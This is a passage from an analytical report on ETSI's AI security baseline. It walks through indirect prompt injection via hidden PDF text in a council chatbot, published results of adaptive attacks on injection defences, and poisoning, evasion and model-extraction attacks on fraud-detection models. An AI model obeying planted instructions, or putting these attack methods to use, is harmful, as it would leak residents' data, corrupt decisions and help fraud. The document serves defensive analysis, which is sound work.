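The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains one of them, the AI Exchange, which covers threats to AI in general and the controls for them. OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Sotiropoulos co-leads. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes how attackers compromise AI systems and what might stop them. The third catalogue is NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote it to give people who write standards and practice guides a common language for this fast-changing subject. It covers types of machine learning, the stages of a system's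 life at which attacks occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

ETSI matches the catalogues to the scenarios. For the requirement to withstand attacks, it refers the chatbot's builder to OWASP's Top 10 and the fraud-detection company to the AI Exchange. It refers the model provider to both ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, while the open-access team may choose between ATLAS and the AI Exchange. This division is sensible because a list of risks in language-model applications would be of little use to a company whose model processes only payment records.

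Relying on outside catalogues also keeps the guide from ageing too quickly, because under ETSI's rules a reference without a date or edition means the latest version. The references to the OWASP AI Exchange and ATLAS work this way, but ETSI specifies the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues had published a new edition in March 2025, two months before the guide came out, and ETSI still listed the old one in the December baseline. Conformance doesn't require using the taxonomy, so the practical effect is small, but a reader who follows the reference will start from an outdated list.

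The clearest example of how a threat leads to controls and tests is indirect prompt injection through PDF files that users upload to the chatbot. ETSI suggests that the Developer warn the System Operator about this threat so that the operator can have PDFs checked. It also includes attacks through PDFs in the security test before release and in the annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system with the owner's permission.

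Most entries don't have such a path. ETSI does not number the threats or link each control to a particular attack in a catalogue, so a company worried about data poisoning has to search the whole guide for the controls that deal with it. For 9 of the 15 provisions under Principles 2 and 6, the threat description starts with the absence or inadequacy of what the provision calls for. The audit trail entry, for example, begins "A lack of audit trails can lead to untraceable changes", which adds little to the provision.

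ETSI also leaves out how likely each threat is, which controls to apply first and how much each control reduces the risk. It asks the company to estimate likelihood and severity, and to rank controls using the company's own scoring system. In one example, ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as high-priority for a chatbot used in recruitment and low-priority for one that summarises internal documents. The difference makes sense if outsiders write the CVs and colleagues write the internal documents, but less so if staff also save emails and suppliers' reports in the internal folder, because outsiders can then plant instructions there too.

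A company needs the missing figures to decide what to buy. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance each year of suffering an attack that would cost its owner €200,000, which is an expected loss of €20,000 a year. A control that prevents half of such attacks is worth up to €10,000 a year, and one that prevents a tenth is worth up to €2,000. The guide could list both as example measures without distinguishing between them.

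ETSI had good reason not to print exact figures. A control's effect depends on the system and the attacker, and attackers adapt, so a percentage from May 2025 could mislead a reader a year later. But ETSI could have given a rough order of priority. Removing a chatbot's access to customer records limits the harm from any successful injection, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, while a filter on incoming text helps only against the attacks it catches. ETSI recommends both, in separate entries, and doesn't compare them. Even for a limit on how often customers may query the provider's model, it suggests "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the provider to choose X.

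### When a system fits two scenarios

Many real systems combine features of several scenarios. Suppose the law firm from the Open-Access LLM scenario runs a downloaded model on its own servers, trains it further on past cases, and lets clients put questions to it through a chatbot on the firm's website. The firm might reasonably consult both the Chatbot App and the Open-Access LLM paragraphs, and on three provisions ETSI gives conflicting advice:

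| Provision | Chatbot App | Open-Access LLM | What the law firm probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-2: protect an API offered to outsiders, for example by limiting requests | Limit requests | Not applicable | A limit, because clients can query the model |
| 5.2.4-1.2: publish hashes of model components made available to others | Not applicable | Publish a hash for each version | No hashes, unless it gives the model to someone else |
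| 5.4.2-3: monitor the model's internal states where this would help security | No action, because another party runs the model | Track internal changes to find the source of reported biases | Its own decision, because it runs the model itself |

If the firm always chose the stricter paragraph, it would publish hashes for a model that nobody else can download, which would be harmless but pointless. Always choosing the lighter one would be worse, because the chatbot would have no limit on requests. Someone could then send it thousands of questions to try to draw out details of confidential cases.

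The firm can resolve the first two conflicts by going back to the provisions. One applies to a Developer that offers an API to external customers or collaborators, and ETSI notes in the guide that limits can also be relevant to user interfaces, such as the firm's chatbot. The other applies only to components that the Developer makes available to others. The third conflict is harder to resolve because ETSI recommends monitoring only where operators and developers "feel" it would help. But the chatbot paragraph includes a reason for doing nothing, and the firm can see that this reason does not apply to it. The guide does not explain why the open-access team is exempt from request limits. The likely reason is that people who download a model run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot limit their requests.

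On other provisions, the firm can combine the two paragraphs. Its audit trail should cover versions of the model and training data, as in the Open-Access LLM scenario, and prompts and retrieved documents, as in the Chatbot App scenario. The combination creates a new risk that neither paragraph mentions. A log of search terms and documents could reveal which client asked about which case. In a separate entry on logging, ETSI does recommend encrypting logs, restricting access to them and leaving out personal data wherever possible.

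The guide would handle mixed systems better if ETSI had tied each control to a few facts about the system, such as who runs the model, who can query it and who receives its weights. The law firm could establish those facts quickly, but it now has to infer which controls apply from paragraphs about other organisations.

ETSI says its examples are neither "exhaustive or limitative", which is a fair reply to anyone who complains that their system is missing, since no guide could describe every system. But it also means that copying a paragraph from the guide doesn't prove that a company meets the provision. ETSI left out how to verify conformity, so a company can't use the guide to check whether its own mix of controls is good enough.

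## The chatbot scenario: controls against prompt injection and data leaks

In one variant of the Chatbot App scenario, a local council's chatbot gives guidance on planning applications and also handles them. The chatbot has to process documents from strangers, some of whom could make a lot of money from the council's decision. NCSC Ireland (2026) uses a similar example in its guidance on adopting AI, a government department's public chatbot for a citizen information service.

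### From upload to harm

ETSI doesn't describe how the council's chatbot works, so some of the details here are assumptions. Suppose residents upload their applications as PDFs, and the chatbot can search the council's planning files, reply to applicants and summarise each application for a planning officer. A landowner who wants permission for twelve flats hides an instruction to the chatbot in the application. The attack then has five steps:

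1. The landowner uploads the PDF, which contains a few lines of white text on a white background.
2. The council's software extracts the text from the PDF. It ignores colour, so the hidden lines come out with the rest.
3. The software builds a prompt. It joins the council's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request for a summary and the extracted text, and sends all of it to the model provider.
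4. The model produces a response. If the attack works, the response follows the hidden lines as well as the council's instructions, or instead of them.
5. The council's software acts on the response. It shows the summary to the officer, or carries out a search or sends a message that the model has requested.

The hidden lines might corrupt the decision by making the model leave a flood risk out of the summary, so that the officer recommends approval. Or they might leak data by making the chatbot look up a neighbour who objected to the flats and include that neighbour's phone number in its reply to the landowner. The landowner does not have to break into the council's network in either case, because the chatbot already has the necessary access.

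### Why the fix for databases does not work here

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers know how to prevent. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a website builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a "surname" box. A visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will execute it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the blank as a surname to look for, even if it looks like a command.

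A language model has no such blank. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The council's instructions and the landowner's hidden lines are both in that sequence. The council can add a sentence telling the model to treat everything after a certain mark as data, but that sentence is part of the same sequence. Training can make the model likely to follow that sentence but can't guarantee it.

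The comparison comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions tricks into using its own greater permissions for them. Here, the landowner can't open the neighbour's file but could trick the chatbot into opening it.

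This is an unproven prediction about current technology. Researchers might one day build a model that receives instructions and data separately. For now, David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" them. He presents his advice as steps aligned with TS 104 223, the forerunner of the ETSI baseline.

### Where each control acts

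ETSI spreads the relevant chatbot controls over many entries in its guide. In the council's case, the main ones act at these steps:

| Step | Example control | Provision | Verb | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Sanitise incoming text | 5.2.1-4.1 | shall | Lowers the chance of success |
| 3 | Validate input to the model | 5.1.2-2 | shall | Lowers the chance of success |
| 3 | Keep every version of the system prompt | 5.1.2-3 | shall | Helps investigation and recovery |
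| 5 | Give the chatbot only the permissions it needs | 5.1.2-6 | shall | Limits damage |
| 5 | Let staff approve or cancel actions | 5.1.4-1 | should | Limits damage |
| Afterwards | Log what the chatbot and its users do | 5.4.2-1 | shall | Helps investigation |
| Afterwards | Analyse the logs | 5.4.2-2 | should | Can cut an attack short |

The verbs apply to the provisions, not to the example controls.

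None of these controls changes what happens inside the model at step 4, because the council uses another company's model. The council can only choose a model that resists injection well. ETSI suggests consulting published benchmarks of the model or running independent tests before using it.

**Input validation.** In the entry for provision 5.1.2-2, ETSI recommends input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". Two other entries use the words "mitigate" and "reduce the risk", which are more accurate. Validation works well for a postcode, which has a fixed format, but a forty-page design statement has none. The council could delete invisible text, which would stop this landowner but not one who put the same lines in ordinary black type in an appendix that nobody reads. The council also cannot reject every document that contains instructions, because a genuine application might ask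 the reader to ignore an earlier drawing.

The provision on sanitising input is also awkwardly worded. ETSI requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model" and again when the model is revised, which may not cover a PDF that the chatbot receives while in use. In the guide, ETSI interprets the duty more broadly to include inputs to the running system. This reading makes more sense for security, but the guide isn't binding.

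Versioning the system prompt would not reveal the landowner's lines, because they never alter the council's stored instructions. It would only help the council rule out or undo an employee's edit.

**Logging.** For the chatbot, ETSI recommends logging details such as times and session numbers, but not full prompts or responses unless they are anonymised or the operator needs them for troubleshooting. David C, by contrast, suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, "potentially including full input and output". ETSI's approach protects residents' privacy better, but the council might know that the chatbot replied to the landowner at 10:14 and not know whose phone number was in the reply. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the PDF, which the council probably needs for its planning records, and to log which files the chatbot opened in each session.

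Logs can also give early warning, but only if somebody looks at them. According to David C, an attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed requests from the chatbot to other systems may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

**Human oversight.** ETSI matches the kind of oversight to the possible harm. If the chatbot books an appointment, staff only need to be able to cancel it. An action with high legal or reputational risk needs an employee's approval first. A planning decision belongs in the second group. But an officer who reads only the chatbot's summary sees the application as the landowner wanted it to appear, so approval on that basis adds little protection. The officer has to read the application itself, at least for the points that would decide the case. Replies to residents are harder to supervise, because a chatbot that waits for an employee to approve every answer loses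 most of its purpose.

### How well filters and trained defences work

Many defences do very well against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods generated attacks, scored the results and used the scores to produce better attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

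Some of the 12 defences were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. These are some of the results for defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
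| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Use a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model again without the user's request and see whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

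The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that a low success rate for known attacks is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. But the figures don't mean that 90% of malicious PDFs would get past a council's filter. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a landowner would not normally see. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best filter.

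*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the attacks two detectors in production use confidently passed were about as likely to work as the ones they caught. When run on two small language models, the passed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37% to 46%. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked. Filtering out the rest is a real benefit, but it is nowhere near enough to protect a neighbour's file by itself.

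The models themselves have become more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. Every model failed sometimes, but the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the council's choice of model matters a good deal.

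By autumn 2026, some newer models had almost eliminated these failures, at least against old attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents searched for attacks, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Across 100 artificial scenarios, the agents tried to make each model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request.

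Even the most robust models followed some planted instructions, and all of them became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Several open-access models, including Kimi K3, had "remarkably low resistance" despite good scores on general benchmarks. A council that picks a model for its price and general ability could easily end up with one of these. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone, not a complete product. The test was also somewhat unusual in using harmless goals. A model may refuse an obviously harmful action even after an injection has fooled it, but that would not help the council much, since looking up a planning file is an ordinary action for its chatbot.

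### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Provision 5.1.2-6 limits what an attacker can reach when an injection succeeds. Following the principle of least privilege, ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. If a council's chatbot can search all 20,000 planning files, a successful injection could expose any of them. If it can open only the file of the applicant it is dealing with, the same injection exposes only what that applicant already submitted. A filter that stops half of all attacks would make a leak less likely, but without restricted permissions, the attacks that got through could still reach all 20,000 files.

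To do this, ETSI suggests considering what would happen if the chatbot used its connections to other systems in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose, and giving a security specialist a list of all the chatbot's permissions and asking how much harm they could do with them. David C recommends a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. So while the council's chatbot reads the landowner's PDF, it should be able to do only what the landowner could.

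*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the best measurement of such limits. It tested Progent, which restricts a model's actions from outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in tasks on the messaging service Slack, 19% of the time in banking tasks and never in office tasks. With Progent, the average across the three was 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but that attack was a single handwritten template, far weaker than the methods of Nasr and colleagues. The paper calls the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive".

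Controls outside the model can also check its answers. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An AI attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts, learning from each round. All five individual defences that depended on a model's judgement eventually failed. Input sanitisation, which is close to what ETSI suggests, failed first, after 39 rounds. The most durable defence, which put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, lasted 277 rounds. A simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

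That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the program searched answers for matching text and Deep and colleagues also detected leaks by searching for matching text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret with a space between each letter, the answer could have passed the filter and been counted as safe. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

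The advice to keep secrets out of prompts is still sound. The council doesn't need to put a database password where the model can repeat it. Residents' data is harder to protect, because whether revealing a phone number counts as a leak depends on who is asking. Permissions on the planning files can restrict access by user, which a filter with a fixed list of forbidden text can't do.

The baseline therefore makes least privilege, the most valuable control in this example, a "shall". The phrase "as required for functionality" weakens it, because the council decides what the chatbot's functions are. If the council wants the chatbot to compare each application with similar ones nearby, the chatbot needs access to other people's files, and provision 5.1.2-6 allows this after a risk assessment. Least privilege also doesn't prevent the misleading summary, because the attack needs only the chatbot's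 permission to read the application and write about it. Only a human check of the original document would reliably limit that harm, but human oversight is a "should" unless the council counts it among its risk controls.

### Whether layers raise the attacker's costs

Defenders reply that no single control has to be perfect, because an attacker must get past all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several detectors that work in different ways are harder to evade than a stronger version of one. This depends on how different the detectors really are. If three filters each miss half of all attacks, only one attack in eight gets past all three when their misses are independent, but half get through when the filters all miss the same attacks.

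There is some evidence that layers help. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. None of these leaks included a complete secret, which would have scored 0.30 on their scale; the worst leak scored 0.10. Each of these defences leaked secrets within 277 rounds when used alone, while the combination held for 500. But Nasr and colleagues got their adaptive attacks through even when they combined several filters. They still consider filters "useful—but limited", because filters block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

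Testing an attack is harder against a council than in a laboratory. A landowner probably has to pay a fee and give a name with each application, and may never see the chatbot's summary, so finding out which hidden text works is slow and risky. The public question box is much better for practice because it answers at once and an attacker can keep trying within the council's request limits. An attacker could also practise at home on the same commercial model. Attacks don't always transfer from one system to another, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identified strategies that worked on models from several families and on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested.

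Layers are therefore likely to stop a casual applicant who has copied a trick from the internet, and to delay someone with a large development at stake. The council should use them, but set the chatbot's permissions on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. The council can consider this in the assessment that provision 5.1.2-1 requires. For simple tasks, ETSI advises considering a more specialised algorithm. Applicants could fill in a form that ordinary software checks, and the council could keep the chatbot for general questions about planning rules, with no access to anybody's file.

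## The fraud-detection scenario: poisoned data and disguised transactions

In ETSI's ML Fraud Detection scenario, a software company retrains a downloaded model and hosts it, which makes the company both Developer and System Operator. The model reads only columns of numbers and categories, so nobody can inject a prompt into it. The scenario covers other attacks, in which criminals tamper with the training data, disguise a fraudulent payment, or use the model's answers to copy it.

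ETSI does not specify the model, but it suggests a simpler one, such as gradient boosting, where decisions have to be transparent. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Companies usually train such models from scratch on their own data, so the suggestion doesn't fit well with a downloaded model. A tabular foundation model such as TabICL, already trained to make predictions from many kinds of tables, would be a more natural starting point.

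### From payment to training label

Suppose a criminal uses a stolen card to buy a €900 phone at two in the morning. In a typical system, the payment goes through six steps:

1. The software turns the payment into features, the values that the model uses. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the time and the merchant's country. Others summarise the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past day.
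2. The model calculates a fraud score, say 0.83.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold, say 0.70.
4. The score is above the threshold, so the bank blocks the payment or sends an alert to an investigator. A payment with a lower score would have gone through.
5. The payment gets a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", from an investigator or from the cardholder's later complaint.
6. The company adds the payment and its label to the data for training the next version of the model.

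The labels that mark payments as fraudulent or legitimate are not always reliable. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators have time to check only a small share of alerts. If a fraudulent payment raises no alert, the bank learns of it only if the customer reports it, perhaps days later, and some customers rarely check their statements. A fraud that nobody reports will probably enter the training data as a legitimate payment.

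The attacks act at different steps and require different things of the attacker:

| Attack | Step | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 5–6 | How payments get their labels | Change labels, or make many payments that nobody reports |
| Evasion | 1 | Roughly which features raise the score | Choose the amount, time or merchant of a fraudulent payment |
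| Extraction | 2–4 | What a valid payment record looks like | Submit many payments and record the answers |

ETSI suggests these main controls:

| Example control | Provision | Verb in the provision | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and sanitise training data | 5.2.1-4.1 | shall | Poisoning |
| Keep versions of datasets and models | 5.2.1-2 | shall | Poisoning (investigation and recovery) |
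| Test against evasion before release | 5.2.5-1 | shall | Evasion |
| Limit API requests and look for probing | 5.2.2-2 | shall | Extraction, and rehearsals for evasion |
| Return risk levels instead of exact scores | 5.2.5-4 | should | Extraction |
| Run adversarial testing tools | 5.2.5-4 | should | Evasion and extraction |
| Monitor drift | 5.4.2-4 | should | Poisoning and evasion, once they have begun |
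| Choose a simpler, explainable model | 5.1.2-1 | shall | None directly; it helps staff check decisions |

### Poisoned labels

An outsider could poison the model without breaking into the company's systems. A gang might open a few hundred accounts, make payments between them that resemble a fraud it is planning, and report none of the payments as fraud. The company would then train its model on hundreds of examples in which the pattern appears harmless.

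*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) argues that poisoning is a minor threat to fraud detection. Training data is generally not available online, unlike the public web pages that a language model might learn from, and a production system handles so many payments that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough of their own. This argument is convincing for attacks meant to make the whole model worse, but less so for an attack on one narrow pattern or one by an employee who can edit labels.

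Fraud is also rare, which helps the attacker. If 1,000 of a million training payments are fraudulent, an employee who relabels 200 of them as legitimate changes only 0.02% of all labels but a fifth of the fraud examples. If all 200 involve gift cards, the model may learn almost nothing about gift-card fraud.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from other kinds of data. Spam filtering is a close analogue because spammers, like fraudsters, want their activity labelled legitimate. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced the accuracy of spam filters.

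The damage from poisoned labels also depends on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels in two image datasets. On handwritten digits, flipping 20% lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, by about 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. This is mildly encouraging for tree-based fraud models, but gradient boosting may fit the false labels more closely because it trains each tree on the errors of the earlier ones. The experiment also measured general damage, while a fraudster would choose which labels to flip.

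This selectiveness makes the data checks in provision 5.2.1-4.1 difficult. For the fraud scenario, ETSI recommends removing "incorrect or malicious entries" from the training data but doesn't explain how to recognise them. A poisoned record can be a real payment with a plausible amount and a false label. Some label-correction methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. That assumption would clearly be false for the gift-card example, and *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees it in practice.

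The guide deals better with insiders. ETSI suggests that staff change training data only through an approved automated process, and that the company get an alert whenever someone changes data or a model outside that process. Versioning lets the company compare the labels before and after a suspicious change, and go back to an earlier model if it can work out when the poisoning began. In the meantime, ETSI suggests falling back on manual processes.

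The downloaded model could itself be poisoned. In one of ETSI's examples, the company finds an undocumented model on a public site and adopts it because it raises fewer false alarms than any other. The baseline allows this if the company justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls. ETSI suggests scanning the file for malicious code, testing the model against attacks and using it only on low-risk cases at first. These precautions are sensible, but they could easily miss a backdoor, because it changes the model's answer only when a particular combination of features appears.

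### Disguised payments

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of evasion on card data. It used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, 492 of them fraudulent, and trained a logistic regression model that caught 92% of the frauds in the test data.

They then assumed that the attacker knew everything about this model and used a standard method, the fast gradient sign method:

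x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the list of the payment's features, x* is the disguised version and J measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the error, and the attack moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases it. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the attack lowers the total for a fraudulent payment by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Modest changes to thirty features can therefore add up to a large change in the total.

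With ε at 2.2, the model caught only 56% of the frauds. Fok and colleagues also gave 36 of the disguised payments to a random forest that had caught nearly every fraud before the attack, and the forest missed 34. The attack used no knowledge of the forest's structure, although both models were trained on the same dataset.

The model still caught at least 56% of frauds at larger values of ε, and Fok and colleagues suggest that the attack has a maximum effect. This is doubtful, because in logistic regression a larger step in the same direction always lowers the weighted total further. The model may have been so certain about some frauds that the software rounded the gradient to zero and left those payments unchanged. The 56% is therefore not a safe lower limit on detection.

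However, a criminal could not carry out this attack as described. To protect cardholders, the dataset's publishers had replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical mixtures of the original ones, and the attack changed each mixture separately. A criminal could lower the amount from 19.73 to 17.53, as in the example Fok and colleagues print, but could not also change each of the 28 hidden mixtures by exactly 2.2 at a checkout. *CaFA* (2025) raises the related problem that attacks on tables may produce records that break the rules linking their fields, such as a merchant's city and country.

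Choosing gradient boosting would not solve the problem. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacked XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, on network-intrusion data. The attack used a substitute model that agreed with the target about 98–99% of the time. In one test, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 26% for random changes of the same maximum size. Some of the changes may be impossible in real network traffic. Foundation models are probably no safer, since *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found them generally more vulnerable than the best conventional models.

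*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a card thief can do in practice. The thief chooses some features of a payment, such as the amount, and knows others, such as the card's brand, but usually does not know the card's history. The thief also cannot practise without risk, because every test is a real payment that might get the card blocked. A laboratory attack that needs thousands of attempts per payment would get all the thief's cards blocked long before it worked.

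However, some real-world conditions favour the thief. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually try to keep their changes invisible to people, but a thief doesn't need to, because investigators see only the payments that the system scores as most suspicious. A strange purchase with a low score goes through without review.

Lunghi and colleagues built an attack for these conditions. Their program sets the transaction features that the thief controls, receives a reward if the payment goes through, and gradually learns which choices work. They report that it was effective against two fraud-detection systems on three datasets. This is better evidence of a practical threat than the experiment in *Foe for Fraud*, although it was still a simulation. A real gang would profit only if its successful frauds brought in more than the blocked cards cost.

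For testing, ETSI recommends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the same free software that Fok and colleagues used. A tester who lets the toolbox change every feature may spend weeks on impossible payments and overlook a simple trick, such as buying from a shop that the cardholder already uses. In ETSI's example of this trick, the developer discovers that the system rejects fewer disguised payments when the customer has used the vendor before, and tells System Operators. They can then, for instance, require an extra login step for unusually large purchases from familiar shops.

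In another example, ETSI has the company switch to a model whose developer has trained it on disguised inputs. This method, adversarial training, works well against the kinds of attack it covers. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) called it "highly incomplete" because it typically gives no guarantee against other kinds and can make the model less accurate on ordinary payments.

### Copying the model

A thief with a copy of the model could test payments on it without losing any cards. A thief at a checkout learns only whether a payment went through. A dishonest client of the software company, or someone with a client's stolen password, is much better placed to make a copy because they can send thousands of invented payments to the API. *TabKD* (2026) explains that many extraction methods also assume the attacker has similar data from which to choose informative queries. Other methods generate artificial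 queries, but they work less well on tabular data, partly because decision trees have no gradient to follow.

ETSI recommends that the company require clients to log in, limit their requests and watch for an unusual number of high-risk queries. These controls make bulk copying slower and easier to notice. They do little about a gang that tests stolen cards at fifty shops, because each test reaches the system as an ordinary payment. The focus on high-risk queries may also be too narrow, since someone mapping the threshold needs payments on both sides of it.

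Replacing exact scores with risk levels such as "high" and "low" gives the attacker less information per query. With exact scores, the attacker might see that cutting the price by €10 lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.81. With risk levels, nothing changes until the payment crosses a boundary. But the attacker can sometimes find a boundary quickly. If a payment is "low" at €0 and "high" at €1,024, and there is only one boundary between them, the attacker can test €512 and then keep halving the remaining range. Ten queries locate the boundary to within €1. Copying the whole model takes far more work because it has many such boundaries, which depend on one another.

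Explanations can remove much of that work. ETSI suggests showing reviewers the main reasons for each decision, using SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed. The review *SoK* (2026) notes that a single gradient-based explanation of a linear model reveals all its weights.

Counterfactual explanations describe what change would have reversed a decision, such as "this payment would have passed at €412", so they reveal a decision boundary to the attacker. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal proved in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) that someone with enough of these explanations can perfectly reconstruct tree-based models, including gradient-boosting models. Attackers can therefore make an exact copy of the model that ETSI recommends for its transparency if the company gives out enough explanations of this kind.

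The conflict is avoidable because ETSI does not recommend counterfactuals and its explanations are mainly for staff who review flagged payments. The company can give detailed reasons to logged-in investigators and only an approval or a refusal to the payer. Hiding part of an explanation is less reliable. In tests on two datasets containing only categorical data, *Cutpurse* (2026) found that withholding the cut-off values in LIME explanations barely hindered an earlier extraction attack.

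### Why monitoring can miss an attack

Evasion can be hard to notice. Suppose a system checks a million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Then criminals learn to disguise their payments, and the system catches only 40% of the frauds.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 400 |
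| Frauds missed | 200 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total alerts | 10,790 | 10,390 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy (share of all payments classified correctly) | 98.98% | 98.94% |

Missed frauds triple, but alerts fall by less than 4%. Even if the system missed every fraud, it would still raise 9,990 alerts, only 7.4% fewer than before. Normal variation from month to month could easily hide a change of that size.

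ETSI's examples would not catch this attack. One sends an alert when the model flags an unusually high number of payments, and another opens an investigation after a 20% rise in fraud signals. Both are triggered by an increase in flagged activity, but successful evasion slightly reduces it. Poisoning that teaches the model to ignore a type of fraud would have the same effect.

ETSI also suggests monitoring prediction accuracy to detect evasion attacks. In the example, accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A model that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, better than the working system. Fok and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with real payments, where accuracy stayed at 99% while the share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%. Their figures imply that the number of alerts fell by only 6% or 7%.

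The share of alerts that turn out to be fraud is a better measure, because it roughly halves. It would also fall if criminals had moved to another bank, so the company also needs to know how many frauds it missed. Customer complaints provide that number, but late. Checking random payments that raised no alert would be faster but very inefficient, because a sample of 1,000 during the attack would contain 0.6 frauds on average. Payments just below the threshold are probably a better place to look, since a thief who stops adjusting as soon as a payment passes will end up there.

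Drift monitoring looks for changes over time in the data or in how it relates to fraud. Under provision 5.4.2-4, ETSI suggests statistical tests for shifts in the pattern of transactions. Its example is criminals who hide their location with VPNs, which makes location less useful to the model. (Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI advises the same company to disable location-based predictions.) These tests can reveal a broad change in behaviour, but 400 newly disguised payments are only 0.04% of a million, too few to noticeably shift the overall distribution of amounts or times. The company would have to test smaller groups, such as first-time purchases of electronics, and would get more false alarms from sales and holidays.

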